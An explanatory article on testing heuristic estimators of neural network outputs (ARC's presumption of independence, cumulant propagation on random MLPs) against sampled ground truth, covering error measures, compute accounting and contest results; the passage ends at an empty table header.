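# Testing heuristic estimators of neural network behaviour against sampled ground truth in small models

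## Estimating a network's behaviour without running it

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. People nearly always estimate a network's average behaviour by running it on many inputs and averaging the results. A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that estimates this average from the weights, without running the network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, introduced the term in 2022 and hopes to use such algorithms to predict harmful outputs too rare to appear in testing.

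A heuristic estimate is a best guess and comes with no guarantee. On small networks, researchers can check how good the guess is by comparing it with the true value.

### The network, its inputs and what people ask about it

The simplest network in these tests is the feedforward network, also known as the multilayer perceptron or MLP. The input is a list of numbers. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and puts the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves a positive total alone and replaces a negative one with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. Neurons in the second hidden layer do the same with the activations of the first, and so on up to the output, which is a plain weighted sum with no ReLU. With two hidden layers and one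 matrix of weights W per step, the whole network is:

output = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x))

The width n is the number of neurons in each layer, and the depth L is the number of hidden layers.

A network's average behaviour depends on the input distribution, which specifies the possible inputs and how often each one occurs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, draw each coordinate of the input independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). When a network has only a limited number of possible inputs, the natural choice is to weight them equally.

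Researchers then usually estimate one of three quantities. The mean activation is the average value of a neuron, or of the output, over the input distribution. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the network gives the right answer. The probability of an output is the share of inputs on which the network produces a particular result, such as a number above 3. Accuracy and probability are also averages, because each is the mean of a score that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. To turn their networks into a test of rare outputs, Wu and colleagues replace the final ReLU with a step function that equals 1 above 3 and 0 below it, so the step's average is the probability of a value above 3.

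An estimator takes the fixed weights of one network and predicts how that network behaves over random inputs. Much of the theory of random networks instead fixes the input and varies the weights, which yields facts about a whole family of networks. Wu and colleagues also average over weights, but only after comparing each network's estimate with that network's true value.

### Sampling and deduction

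Sampling, or Monte Carlo estimation, is the baseline that other methods need to outperform. It involves drawing N random inputs, running the network on each and averaging the results. It works on any network and requires no knowledge of what the weights do. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs.

Sampling estimates the probability of rare outputs poorly. If an output occurs on one input in a million, a sample of a thousand inputs will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be zero. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) note in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* that distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, while for many circuits a deductive argument can do so in exponentially less time.

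The definition of a heuristic estimator starts from the proof checker, a program that takes a statement and a purported proof and returns "true", "false" or "no verdict". A heuristic estimator takes a formal expression for a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and always returns a number, its best guess given those arguments. With no arguments, it returns a default. The input is a set of arguments because a new argument can change the answer. One argument may give a reason for the quantity to be large and another a reason for it to be small, and the estimator has to combine them.

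Read literally, this definition also includes sampling, as Christiano and colleagues concede. They therefore focus on what they call deductive estimators, which work forwards from a network's definition to its consequences. Sampling is inductive, because we observe the consequences and infer that something in the network produces them, without learning what it is. Sampling would give the same answer even if the circuit were cryptographically obfuscated so that nobody could follow its workings.

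ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference between sampling and deductive estimation with an example. Suppose a crude argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but running the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs gives 1 every time. A sampling method would answer 1, because it treats the 100 inputs as representative. A deductive method should answer 100/2ⁿ, because the 100 known outputs give no structural reason to revise the estimate of 0 for the rest. Sampling is clearly the better choice here. ARC replies that if the network really does output 1 on every input, then a short explanation of that fact exists, and the estimator should receive it as one of its arguments. This is a conjecture, and much of the research programme depends on it.

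A deductive estimator may still run the network in some cases. ARC describes a circuit with 100 input bits of which only the first ten matter, and which happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of the 1,024 settings of those ten bits. The 49 per cent arose by chance, so no argument could explain it, and a deductive estimator should check all 1,024 cases. ARC's rule of thumb is that a deductive method avoids random or pseudorandom sampling, though ARC admits that the rule is not entirely correct. Nobody has a formal definition of a deductive estimator. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that Wu and colleagues produce their estimates for random networks "without running the model even once", so the question of when running is allowed hardly arises there.

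Neyman (2024) uses the term "deductive estimation" in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, and ARC now prefers "mechanistic estimate" for the output of such an algorithm.

### The presumption of independence

A deductive estimator has difficulty when it must combine two quantities whose relation is unknown. The average of a product XY depends on how X and Y vary together, and in a network with thousands of neurons nobody can work out every such relation. Christiano and colleagues propose the presumption of independence as a default. With no information about the relation, the estimator takes the average of XY to be the average of X times the average of Y, and revises this estimate if a connection is found. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating essentially the same rule in 2012.

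Their leading example comes from number theory. A random whole number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with a probability of about 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes up to N that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Known corrections, chiefly for the fact that x + 2 must be odd if x is an odd prime, raise this estimate by about 30 per cent. No one has proved even that there are infinitely many such pairs, but few number theorists would expect the estimate to be far off.

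The same reasoning gives the same estimate, N/(ln N)², for pairs of primes that differ by 1. But the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Nothing in the original calculation indicates this error. The probabilities in such an argument account for chance variation, but not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a dependence between the numbers.

In a network or circuit, overlooked correlations usually come from a shared input. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a small logic circuit with three input bits, in which the last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate gates does. Assuming independence, each intermediate gate is on with probability 3/8, so the circuit should output 1 with probability 30/64, or 47 per cent. The true probability, found by trying all eight inputs, is 2/8, or 25 per cent. The estimate is too high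 because the two intermediate gates share an input, so they are on together much more often than they would be if they were independent.

When an event is rare, estimating its probability without sampling it directly can save far more runs, but a wrong assumption can also cause a far larger error. ARC imagines a detector that fires only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the detector fires with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Confirming that by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about three million. In ARC's example, independence follows from an understanding of the network's structure. If someone assumed independence but the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶ and the estimate would be too small by a factor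 of a trillion.

Default guesses can also contradict each other. Suppose X, Y and Z each have variance 1, and the covariance (a measure of how strongly two quantities move together) is 0.9 both for X and Y and for Y and Z. If nobody has computed the covariance of X and Z, the default sets it to zero. The variance of X − 2Y + Z is then −1.2, which is impossible because a variance can't be negative. Guessing 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance instead gives a valid variance of 0.42, but Christiano and colleagues found no efficient way to extend this repair to more complicated relations.

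Researchers listed six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and it should respect proofs, such as a proof that some quantity cannot be negative. They knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. There is therefore no ready-made mathematical guarantee that a given method is sound, so researchers test it instead.

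### Why the tests use small networks

Testing a heuristic estimator requires a ground truth, a value to check the estimate against, that is much more accurate than the estimate itself. This is demanding because the estimator is meant to be more accurate than sampling with the same compute. An ordinary sample is inadequate as ground truth because its own error would obscure the estimator's error.

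In a very small network, a formula may give the exact answer. If there are few possible inputs, a computer can try them all. The circuit above has eight and a ten-bit input has 1,024 possible values, but 100 bits allow about 10³⁰, which is too many to try. The remaining option is to estimate the ground truth from a sample far larger than any estimator's budget allows. Wu and colleagues ran each of their networks, which have widths from 4 to 256, on 2³⁴ random inputs, or about 17 billion. At width 256 with four hidden layers, a single run takes about 650,000 floating-point operations (FLOPs, the basic unit for measuring computation), so the ground truth for one network takes roughly 10¹⁶ FLOPs. A language model with 100 billion weights needs about 300,000 times as many operations as one such run to process a single fragment of a word.

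Even a sample of 17 billion runs is too small to test estimates for very rare events. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ would occur about 170 times, enough to measure its probability to within about 8 per cent. But one with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ would occur once or twice, if at all, which is too few to tell whether an estimate was right.

Small tests are also convenient because the experimenter chooses the input distribution and can write down a formula for it. An estimator that starts from such a formula can't be used when none is available, as with the messages people type into a chatbot. Wu and colleagues list the extension to distributions known only through examples as an open problem.

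### A network with two neurons

One network small enough to work through by hand has a single input x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and two hidden neurons with weights 1 and −1. Their activations are ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the output is the sum of the two. If x is 2, the activations are 2 and 0; if x is −2, they are 0 and 2. The output is 2 in both cases, and in general it is |x|, the absolute value of x.

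Each neuron is zero half the time and has a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. (Formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU with normally distributed input go back at least to Frey and Hinton in 1999, according to Wu and colleagues.) The two means add up to about 0.798, which is the mean of |x|. Any method that adds the neuron means gets this exactly right, whether or not it assumes the neurons are independent, because the mean of a sum always equals the sum of the means.

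Assuming that the neurons are independent does not affect the mean, but it nearly doubles the variance. The average square of each activation is 1/2, and subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of 0.341 per neuron. If the neurons were independent, the variance of the output would be the sum of these, 0.682. But the neurons are never active at the same time, so their product is always zero. The product of their means is 0.399², or 0.159, so their covariance is −0.159. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance, so the actual variance is 0.682 − 0.318, or 0.363 when calculated from unrounded values.

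Suppose next that we want the probability that the output, |x|, exceeds 3. This happens when x is above 3 or below −3, which has probability 0.0027. An estimator that tracks only a mean and a variance has to assume a shape for the distribution, usually a Gaussian (the normal bell curve). A Gaussian with mean 0.798 and the wrong variance of 0.682 gives a probability of 0.0038. With the correct variance of 0.363, it gives 0.00013.

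So the estimate that rests on a false assumption is about 40 per cent too high, while the one that uses the true mean and variance is too low by a factor of 21. The second error comes from the Gaussian shape. The values of |x| never fall below zero and trail off slowly to the right, but the Gaussian with the same mean and variance is symmetric, so it places 9 per cent of its probability below zero and far too little above 3. Matching the mean exactly, or even both the mean and the variance, is weak evidence that a method will estimate the tail well.

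The independence assumption gives a good estimate at a threshold of 3 only by luck. It makes the variance too large, the Gaussian shape makes the tail too thin, and the two errors happen to cancel. At a threshold of 6, the same method gives an estimate that is 13 times too low. The estimate is even further off at a threshold of 3 if both hidden neurons compute ReLU(x), so that they are always active together and the output is 2 ReLU(x). Each neuron on its own has the same mean and variance as before, so a method that treats the neurons as independent still gives 0.0038, while the true probability is now 0.067.

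| Method | Opposite neurons: variance | Opposite neurons: chance of output above 3 | Identical neurons: variance | Identical neurons: chance of output above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent neurons, Gaussian shape | 0.682 | 0.0038 | 0.682 | 0.0038 |
| True variance, Gaussian shape | 0.363 | 0.00013 | 1.363 | 0.030 |
| Truth | 0.363 | 0.0027 | 1.363 | 0.067 |

The ranking reverses on the network with identical neurons. The estimate that uses the correct variance is within a factor of about two of the true value, while the estimate that assumes independence is off by a factor of 17.

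Christiano and colleagues expected reversals of this kind, because a valid argument can move an estimate away from the truth. In their example, three unknown quantities are each either +1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that one of them is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. They concluded that no estimator can be guaranteed to become more accurate with every correct piece of information.

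So a close match on a single network is weak evidence for the estimation method. Wu and colleagues ran their own test of rare outputs on 205 random networks, also with a threshold of 3.

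## How an estimate is scored against ground truth

Exact calculation and trying every input both give the true value up to rounding error. When neither is possible, the true value is estimated by sampling, and the sampling noise becomes part of the score.

### Where the true value comes from

A network's average output can be calculated exactly if it has one hidden layer and its inputs are independent standard normal variables. Each hidden neuron then receives a weighted sum of the inputs, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖w‖, the length of the neuron's weight vector. The neuron's average ReLU activation is ‖w‖/√(2π), and the network's average output is the weighted sum of these averages. This method doesn't work for a second hidden layer, because its neurons add up ReLU activations, which are not normal. The estimators that Wu and colleagues test are also exact with one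 hidden layer, so a one-layer network can be used to find bugs in the code but not to determine which estimator is best.

A formula sometimes works for a more complicated network if the network is tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks, includes one with ten parameters that takes two numbers and outputs which is smaller. The plane of possible inputs divides into a few wedges, and the network's output is linear within each. The error rate is therefore the fraction of the full circle taken up by the inputs it gets wrong. ARC puts the rate at about 1 in 13,000 and could have calculated it as precisely as the computer's rounding allows. The number of linear pieces grows exponentially with depth, so this approach soon becomes impractical.

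Trying every input works for a network of any depth, but even a small language model has too many possible inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests small models with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens (words or fragments of words). (This Wu is Gabriel Wu, while "Wu and colleagues" refers to Wilson Wu.) There are about 2.3 billion possible two-token inputs and about 10¹⁴ three-token inputs, and the inputs in the test are at least 21 tokens long.

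A very large sample needs only a way to draw inputs and enough computing power to run the network on them. Wu and Hilton used 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) for each model and input distribution, a quarter of the 2³⁴ that Wu and colleagues used for each random network.

### How much noise a sampled truth adds

Let μ be the true average output, σ² the variance of a single output and M the number of inputs in the ground-truth sample. The sample average has variance σ²/M. If the estimate does not depend on that sample, the squared gap between the two has an expected value of

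(estimate − μ)² + σ²/M.

The cross term is zero because the sample average is unbiased, so its errors above and below μ cancel on average. Dividing by σ² gives the variance-normalised mean squared error, in which the first term is the estimator's real error and the second is 1/M.

With M = 2³⁴ inputs, 1/M is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. An estimator with a real error of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about 6 per cent worse than it is, but the test could not distinguish an estimator with an error of 10⁻¹² from a perfect one. Keeping the distortion below 1 per cent generally requires a ground-truth sample at least a hundred times larger than the sample that would match the estimator's accuracy.

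The same calculation applies to the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a 2026 AIcrowd contest on deeper random networks. The contest does not divide its errors by the variance, so the noise depends on the variance as well as on M. AIcrowd's *How Ground Truth Is Generated* gives an average variance of about 0.18 and a sample of a billion inputs, which sets a floor of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. For contestants who generate their own ground truth with the default 2.56 million inputs, the floor is about 7 × 10⁻⁸, more than a quarter of one strong entry's 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ error on fresh networks.

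The derivation fails if the estimate and the ground truth share inputs. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, a write-up by another contestant, describes a local test in which the small sample was the first part of the large one. When a small sample of N inputs is taken from a large one of M, the expected squared gap is σ²(1/N − 1/M) instead of σ²(1/N + 1/M). If N is half of M, the expected squared gap is σ²/M, although the small sample's true expected squared error is 2σ²/M and independent samples would give a gap of 3σ²/M.

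Noise is a bigger problem for rare outputs. The sampled probability is the number of hits (inputs that produce the output) divided by M. An output with probability p produces pM hits on average, with a standard deviation of √(Mp(1 − p)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative standard error:

√((1 − p)/(pM)).

For small p, the relative error is close to one over the square root of the expected number of hits. Wu and Hilton study outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁵, their 2³² inputs produce about 43,000 hits, and the relative error is 0.5 per cent. At 10⁻⁹, they produce 4.3 hits on average, so the sampled ground truth has a relative error of about 48 per cent.

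Wu and Hilton's selection of outputs biases the ground truth upward at the bottom of the range. They chose from outputs whose sampled probability was between the two limits, and meeting the lower limit requires at least five hits. An output with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ has about a 7 per cent chance of reaching five hits, and its sampled probability would then be more than double the true one. Scoring against a second sample would remove this bias.

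### What each error measure rewards

Variance-normalised mean squared error can be read as a sample size, because sampling N inputs gives an average score of 1/N. A score of 0.0001 means an estimate is about as accurate as an average over 10,000 inputs. The measure is misleading for rare outputs. A yes-or-no output with a small probability p has a variance of about p, so an estimator that always answers zero scores about p²/p, or p. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, this useless answer scores as well as a sample of a billion inputs.

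For rare outputs, Wu and colleagues therefore use relative root mean squared error. They group outputs into buckets by true probability, each covering a factor of ten, and divide the root mean squared error in each bucket by the root mean squared true probability in that bucket. An estimator that always answers zero has a relative error of 100 per cent.

Ordinary sampling does worse than that when p is below 1/N. If p is 10⁻⁶ and N is 10,000, about 99 samples in 100 contain no hits and give an estimate of zero. The remaining one usually contains a single hit and gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times too high. The relative error is about 1,000 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the sample with a hit.

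Relative error penalises low estimates only lightly. An estimate below the truth can't have an error above 100 per cent, so one that is ten times too low scores 90 per cent and one that is a trillion times too low scores almost 100 per cent. Squared error of log probability, (ln p − ln q)², where p is the truth and q the estimate, avoids this because it depends only on the ratio of the two. An estimate ten times too high gets the same score as one ten times too low.

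Wu and Hilton's main measure is the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero when q equals p, and it penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates. When the estimate is too low, the p/q term grows in proportion to the factor by which q is too low. When the estimate is too high, p/q shrinks towards zero and the loss grows only logarithmically. The table gives the loss for three estimates of an output whose true probability is 10⁻⁶.

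| Measure (lower is better) | Estimate 10⁻⁵ (ten times too high) | Estimate 10⁻⁷ (ten times too low) | Estimate 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-normalised mean squared error | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Relative root mean squared error | 900% | 90% | 100% |
| Squared error of log probability | 5.3 | 5.3 | infinite |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 1.4 | 6.7 | infinite |

The low estimate scores better on the first two measures, the two estimates tie on the third, and the high one scores better on the Itakura–Saito loss. An estimate that is too low is usually the worse mistake when someone is checking whether a dangerous output is rare enough to ignore. Wu and Hilton give a different reason for choosing the Itakura–Saito loss. They wanted a measure that stays sensitive at very small probabilities and is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that an uncertain forecaster minimises the expected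 loss by reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible.

Squared log error lacks the second property. Suppose a forecaster thinks p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, the best answer is the average, about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Under squared log error, it is 10⁻⁷, 50 times lower. Wu and Hilton report both measures and find the same overall pattern.

Both measures need a way to handle estimates of zero, which several of the methods often produce. Wu and Hilton replace every estimate x with ax^c + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss. The constant b keeps the result above zero. They fit the formula separately for each method and input distribution, and score each output using a fit to the other outputs, so that an output does not influence its own correction.

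The fit also changes what the score measures. A method whose estimates are always ten times too low is not penalised, because the fit multiplies them by ten. The published losses therefore measure how well a method tracks differences between outputs after calibration against known probabilities, not how far its raw estimate would be from the truth for an output too rare to measure.

### Surprise accounting

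An accurate number may come with no understanding of why it is right. Surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduces, scores the explanation behind an estimate by counting the coincidences it leaves unexplained. The unit is the bit. An event with a probability of one half is worth one bit of surprise, and an event with a probability of one in 1,024 is worth ten. The total has two parts:

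total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first part counts the details that the explanation needs from the network and that could have been different. The second measures how unlikely the observed behaviour still is, given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE on all 256 settings. With no explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 256 bits. An observer may notice that the last gate is an OR, which takes one bit to state. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so each output now takes log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits, and the total falls to about 107 bits.

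Another pattern, in the NOT gates, takes 15 bits to describe and saves only slightly more than that. But with a pattern in the AND and OR gates, which takes 7 bits, it shows that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. One of the halves must then be TRUE, so nothing remains to explain. The total is 23 bits.

An estimate can have zero error and still score badly on this measure. Trying all 256 inputs gives the exact probability but leaves the full 256 bits of surprise. ARC compares an explanation's total with the amount of optimisation that produced the network, also measured in bits. Choosing the best of 1,024 random candidates, for instance, applies ten bits of optimisation. If the total is no higher than the optimisation, ARC calls the explanation a full understanding. ARC now relies mostly on mean squared error, which is easier to work with and closer to the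 practical goal of estimating rare probabilities.

### Comparing at equal cost

Sampling can reach any desired accuracy with enough runs, so an estimator's error means little unless its compute is also reported. The standard comparison plots error against compute, measured in FLOPs, on logarithmic axes. Doubling the number of runs doubles the compute used for sampling and halves its variance-normalised error, so sampling appears as a straight line falling from left to right. An estimator beats sampling if its point lies below this line. If the point is a factor of 100 below, the estimator has 100 times less error than sampling at the same compute or, equivalently, needs 100 times less compute for the same error.

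For example, covariance propagation carries the means and covariances of the activations through the network one layer at a time. Wu and colleagues count about 480 million FLOPs for this on a network of width 256 with four hidden layers. That is enough compute to run the network about 730 times, so the method has to score below 1/730, or about 0.0014, to beat sampling.

The result depends on how people count FLOPs. With eight layers, Wu and colleagues' formula for covariance propagation gives about 950 million FLOPs. AIcrowd's *Scoring Model* lists about 404 million for its own version of the method at the same width and depth. Implementation and counting rules can therefore change the FLOP count for much the same method by more than a factor of two.

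A more debatable choice is to leave repeated work out of the FLOP count. The covariance of neurons 1 and 2 is the same as that of neurons 2 and 1, and the more elaborate estimators track higher-order statistics, called cumulants, with even more repetition. A fourth-order cumulant of four different neurons appears 24 times in the full table. Wu and colleagues' code computes all the copies, but they count FLOPs as if it avoided the repetition with specialised routines that they had not yet written. For wide networks, the FLOP count for multiplying a table by the weights is 3/4 of the work actually done for covariances, 7/18 for third-order cumulants and 5/32 for fourth-order ones. The reduction is largest for the estimators that need the most compute, up to a factor of about six. The saving is possible in principle, and Wu and colleagues don't assume any cleverer shortcuts, but their plots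 show fewer FLOPs than their code performs.

They also assume that all methods multiply matrices in the ordinary way. Strassen's algorithm does the same multiplication with fewer operations, and it can speed up sampling too, because running many inputs at once means multiplying large matrices. In *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator*, the pseudonymous contest entrant skibidi toilet (2026) calculates that three levels of a variant of this algorithm reduce the billed computation to 74 per cent of the ordinary method's.

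Changing the number format reduced metered compute even more. The contest supplies weights as 64-bit numbers and counts 64-bit arithmetic as twice as much compute as 32-bit arithmetic. Converting the weights to 32 bits halved skibidi toilet's score (lower is better), while the estimator's error rose by only 0.008 per cent. The organisers know that their meter can distort the ranking. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* asks contestants to report any operation whose compute is miscounted instead of exploiting it. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* promised to re-score earlier entries after any major change to how compute is counted.

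Timing the programs avoids these counting rules but makes the result depend on the quality of the code and the machine. Wu and colleagues timed their estimators on graphics processors. The estimators still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but they generally did worse relative to sampling than when compute was measured in FLOPs. Wu and colleagues say that most of the time went on a small share of the operations, which they had written inefficiently in Python, and that better code should close much of the gap. The contest combines both approaches by converting time spent outside its metered operations into FLOPs, at 100 billion FLOPs per second.

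Wu and Hilton instead count runs of the model and give each method a budget of roughly 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Methods with the same budget can still use different amounts of computation. The importance sampling methods look for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then correct for the search. They also run the model backwards to calculate gradients, which the budget does not count, and one of them uses 50% more runs to warm up. They need new runs for every output, whereas another method, which extrapolates from the model's internal activations, reuses the same 65,536 runs for all 256 outputs in a test. Estimating all 256 probabilities would therefore take at least 256 times as many runs with importance sampling, even though the methods are compared as if their budgets were equal.

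### Why the error is an average over networks

An estimate may closely match one network by luck. Repeating the calculation does not help, because many heuristic estimators involve no randomness and give the same error every time. For random networks, the estimator can be tested again on new weights. Wu and colleagues average the squared error over all the outputs of networks with five different sets of random weights, a total of 1,280 outputs at width 256. These outputs are not independent tests, because all the outputs of one network depend on the same hidden layers.

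Trained networks take more compute to replace. ARC prefers to retrain the network from different random seeds, and *AlgZoo* supplies five such versions of some networks for this purpose. A method that needs less compute is to add enough random noise to one trained network's weights to change its accuracy significantly, then average the estimator's squared error over many noisy copies. But the noise damages whatever structure training produced, so an estimator that relies on that structure may do worse on the copies than on the original, and one that treats weights as random may do better.

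The number of networks needed depends on how much the error varies between them. In skibidi toilet's measurements on random networks, the standard deviation of the squared error was about 75 per cent of its average. Averaging over five such networks would give a standard error of about 34 per cent, and averaging over 100 would reduce it to 7.5 per cent. This is good enough to confirm a hundredfold advantage over sampling but far too coarse to detect a small improvement. Running both estimators on the same networks and comparing their errors network by network removes most of the variation. With this method, skibidi toilet measured an improvement of 0.71 per cent to within about 0.02 percentage points.

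Reusing the same networks to choose between many versions of an estimator creates a different problem, because the version that scores best may just be lucky on those networks. Skibidi toilet's estimator includes an arbitrary random setting that has no effect on its expected error. Choosing the best value of this setting on a fixed set of 50 networks appeared to improve the score by 17.7 per cent. The whole gain was luck, so skibidi toilet rejected the change. The final test used 100 networks that had not been used for tuning. Wu and Hilton similarly developed their methods on four input distributions and held back another four until the methods were final.

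## Average outputs of random networks

In May 2026, Wu and colleagues reported results for cumulant propagation, a method that estimates the average outputs of random networks without running them. It carries the means and covariances of the activations from one layer to the next and, at higher settings, also the cumulants that measure departures from a Gaussian shape. On networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's error for the same compute. The advantage shrank quickly in deeper networks, and at eight hidden layers the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

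### The networks and the estimators

The networks had ReLU activations, widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. Each weight came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard choice that keeps activations from growing or shrinking from layer to layer.

Wu and colleagues used the same five sets of random weights at every depth and stopped after different numbers of layers. The four-layer and eight-layer networks therefore share their first four layers, and an unusual draw of weights in those layers affects both results. The averages also cover far fewer outputs in narrow networks, because each network has as many outputs as neurons in a layer. Five networks of width 4 have only 20 outputs in total, compared with 1,280 at width 256.

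The maximum order K, which ran from 1 to 4, determines which statistics the estimator tracks. With K = 1 it tracks the mean of every neuron and a single average variance for the whole layer. K = 2 adds the full covariance matrix, and K = 3 and K = 4 add third-order and fourth-order cumulants. A factorised version stores the highest-order cumulants in a compact form. It gives the same answer as the basic version and needs fewer FLOPs if the network is wide enough for its depth. An augmented version also tracks part of the next order, which lowers the error but requires more computation. A fourth version is both factorised and augmented.

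### Error at equal compute

At width 256, the two factorised versions had around 1,000 times less error than sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and around 10 to 100 times less in networks with four. In networks with eight, they had more error than sampling once K reached 4. According to Wu and colleagues, theory implies that K = 4 would have less error than sampling at eight layers if the networks were wider.

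The gains at four layers hold over about seven orders of magnitude of compute, but the baseline is weak at the bottom of that range. K = 1 takes about 1.1 million FLOPs, less than two runs of the network, so it is compared with an average over one or two random inputs.

Covariance propagation (K = 2) is a more serious test. With four layers, it takes about as much computation as 730 runs, so it has to score below 0.0014 to beat sampling. If it beats sampling by a factor of 10 to 100, its score is between 0.00014 and 0.000014.

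An outside measurement falls within that range. A contestant in the White-Box Estimation Challenge compared a K = 2 estimator with sampling on fresh random networks and posted the results in a reply to *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*. At width 256 with four layers, the estimator's error was 0.02 times that of a 512-input sample. Such a sample scores 1/512, so the estimator scored about 0.00004, roughly 35 times better than the threshold of 0.0014. The comparison is approximate because the contestant estimated averages just after the last ReLU instead of after the next weighted sum, and compared medians over networks instead of means.

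The thousandfold lead at two layers is near the limit of what can be measured against the ground truth. At that depth, the leading terms of the FLOP formula for factorised K = 4 come to about 1.6 million runs, so a thousandfold lead would mean a score of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The ground truth is a sample of 2³⁴ inputs, and its noise is about a tenth of that score.

Quasi-Monte Carlo methods usually make the average settle faster than plain sampling does, because they choose inputs that cover the space more evenly than random ones. Wu and colleagues tried scrambled Sobol sequences, a standard quasi-Monte Carlo method. These reduced error by a factor of 1 to 10 compared with plain sampling, which they describe as a significantly smaller gain than that from their own algorithms. The difference is clear at two layers, but at four layers the ranges meet, since a tenfold gain from quasi-Monte Carlo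 would cancel a tenfold lead by their algorithms over plain sampling.

### Width

In theory, the error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network's width n grows. Doubling the width should therefore halve the error for K = 1 and divide it by 16 for K = 4. On networks with four hidden layers, the measured errors followed this prediction closely at large widths. Wu and colleagues prove the prediction only for polynomial activation functions, so these measurements are useful evidence that it also holds for ReLU.

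At small widths, raising K can make the estimate worse. The higher cumulants correct a Gaussian approximation, and they are reliably small only when each neuron sums many inputs. Narrow networks with many layers gave the worst results. Some of their variance-normalised errors exceeded 10, where 1 is the error of running the network once on a random input. K = 2 is more robust at small widths. Wu and colleagues report that its error is still good at width 8, and they used it at that width to train a small four-layer network.

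### Depth

The error increases with depth. At width 256, it grew roughly in proportion to Lᴷ once the depth L was large, whereas the variance-normalised error of sampling is 1/N for N samples at every depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where n is the width.

This growth accounts for most of the decline between two and eight layers. Doubling the depth multiplies the K = 4 error by about 16 and roughly doubles the compute the factorised estimator needs relative to one run of the network. Its advantage over sampling should therefore fall by a factor of about 32. An advantage of 1,000 at two layers would become about 30 at four layers and about 1 at eight, close to what the experiment found. For K = 2, the error only quadruples and the relative compute hardly changes, so the simpler estimator's advantage shrinks more slowly with depth.

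The evidence for the exponent was weak at first. The paper's graph of error against depth includes lines drawn through the deepest measurement, with slopes fixed in advance at K. In *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*, a 2026 contest write-up, Cipo objected that such lines are a check over a limited range and not a fit of the exponent. Cipo then fitted the exponent using 30 new networks of width 256 and depths from 8 to 32 layers. It was 4.13 for K = 4 (95 per cent interval 3.94 to 4.36) and 2.69 for K = 3 (2.45 to 2.94). For K = 3, the error therefore grew slightly more slowly than L³, which the conjecture allows because it only sets an upper limit.

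By 32 layers in Cipo's test, factorised K = 3 had about 13 times the error of a plain sample of 64,000 inputs. The sample used about 2.7 times as much compute as K = 3, but with equal compute K = 3 would still have nearly five times the sample's error. K = 4 had about six times the sample's error, although it needed on the order of a hundred times the sample's compute.

### Width and depth together

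The measurements posted under *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* show, for K = 2, whether extra width makes up for extra depth. Cipo's networks could not show this because they all had the same width. The measurements cover widths up to 1,024, four times the largest that Wu and colleagues tested. The table gives the estimator's error divided by the error from sampling with the same compute, so a value below 1 means that the estimator was more accurate.

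| Hidden layers | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
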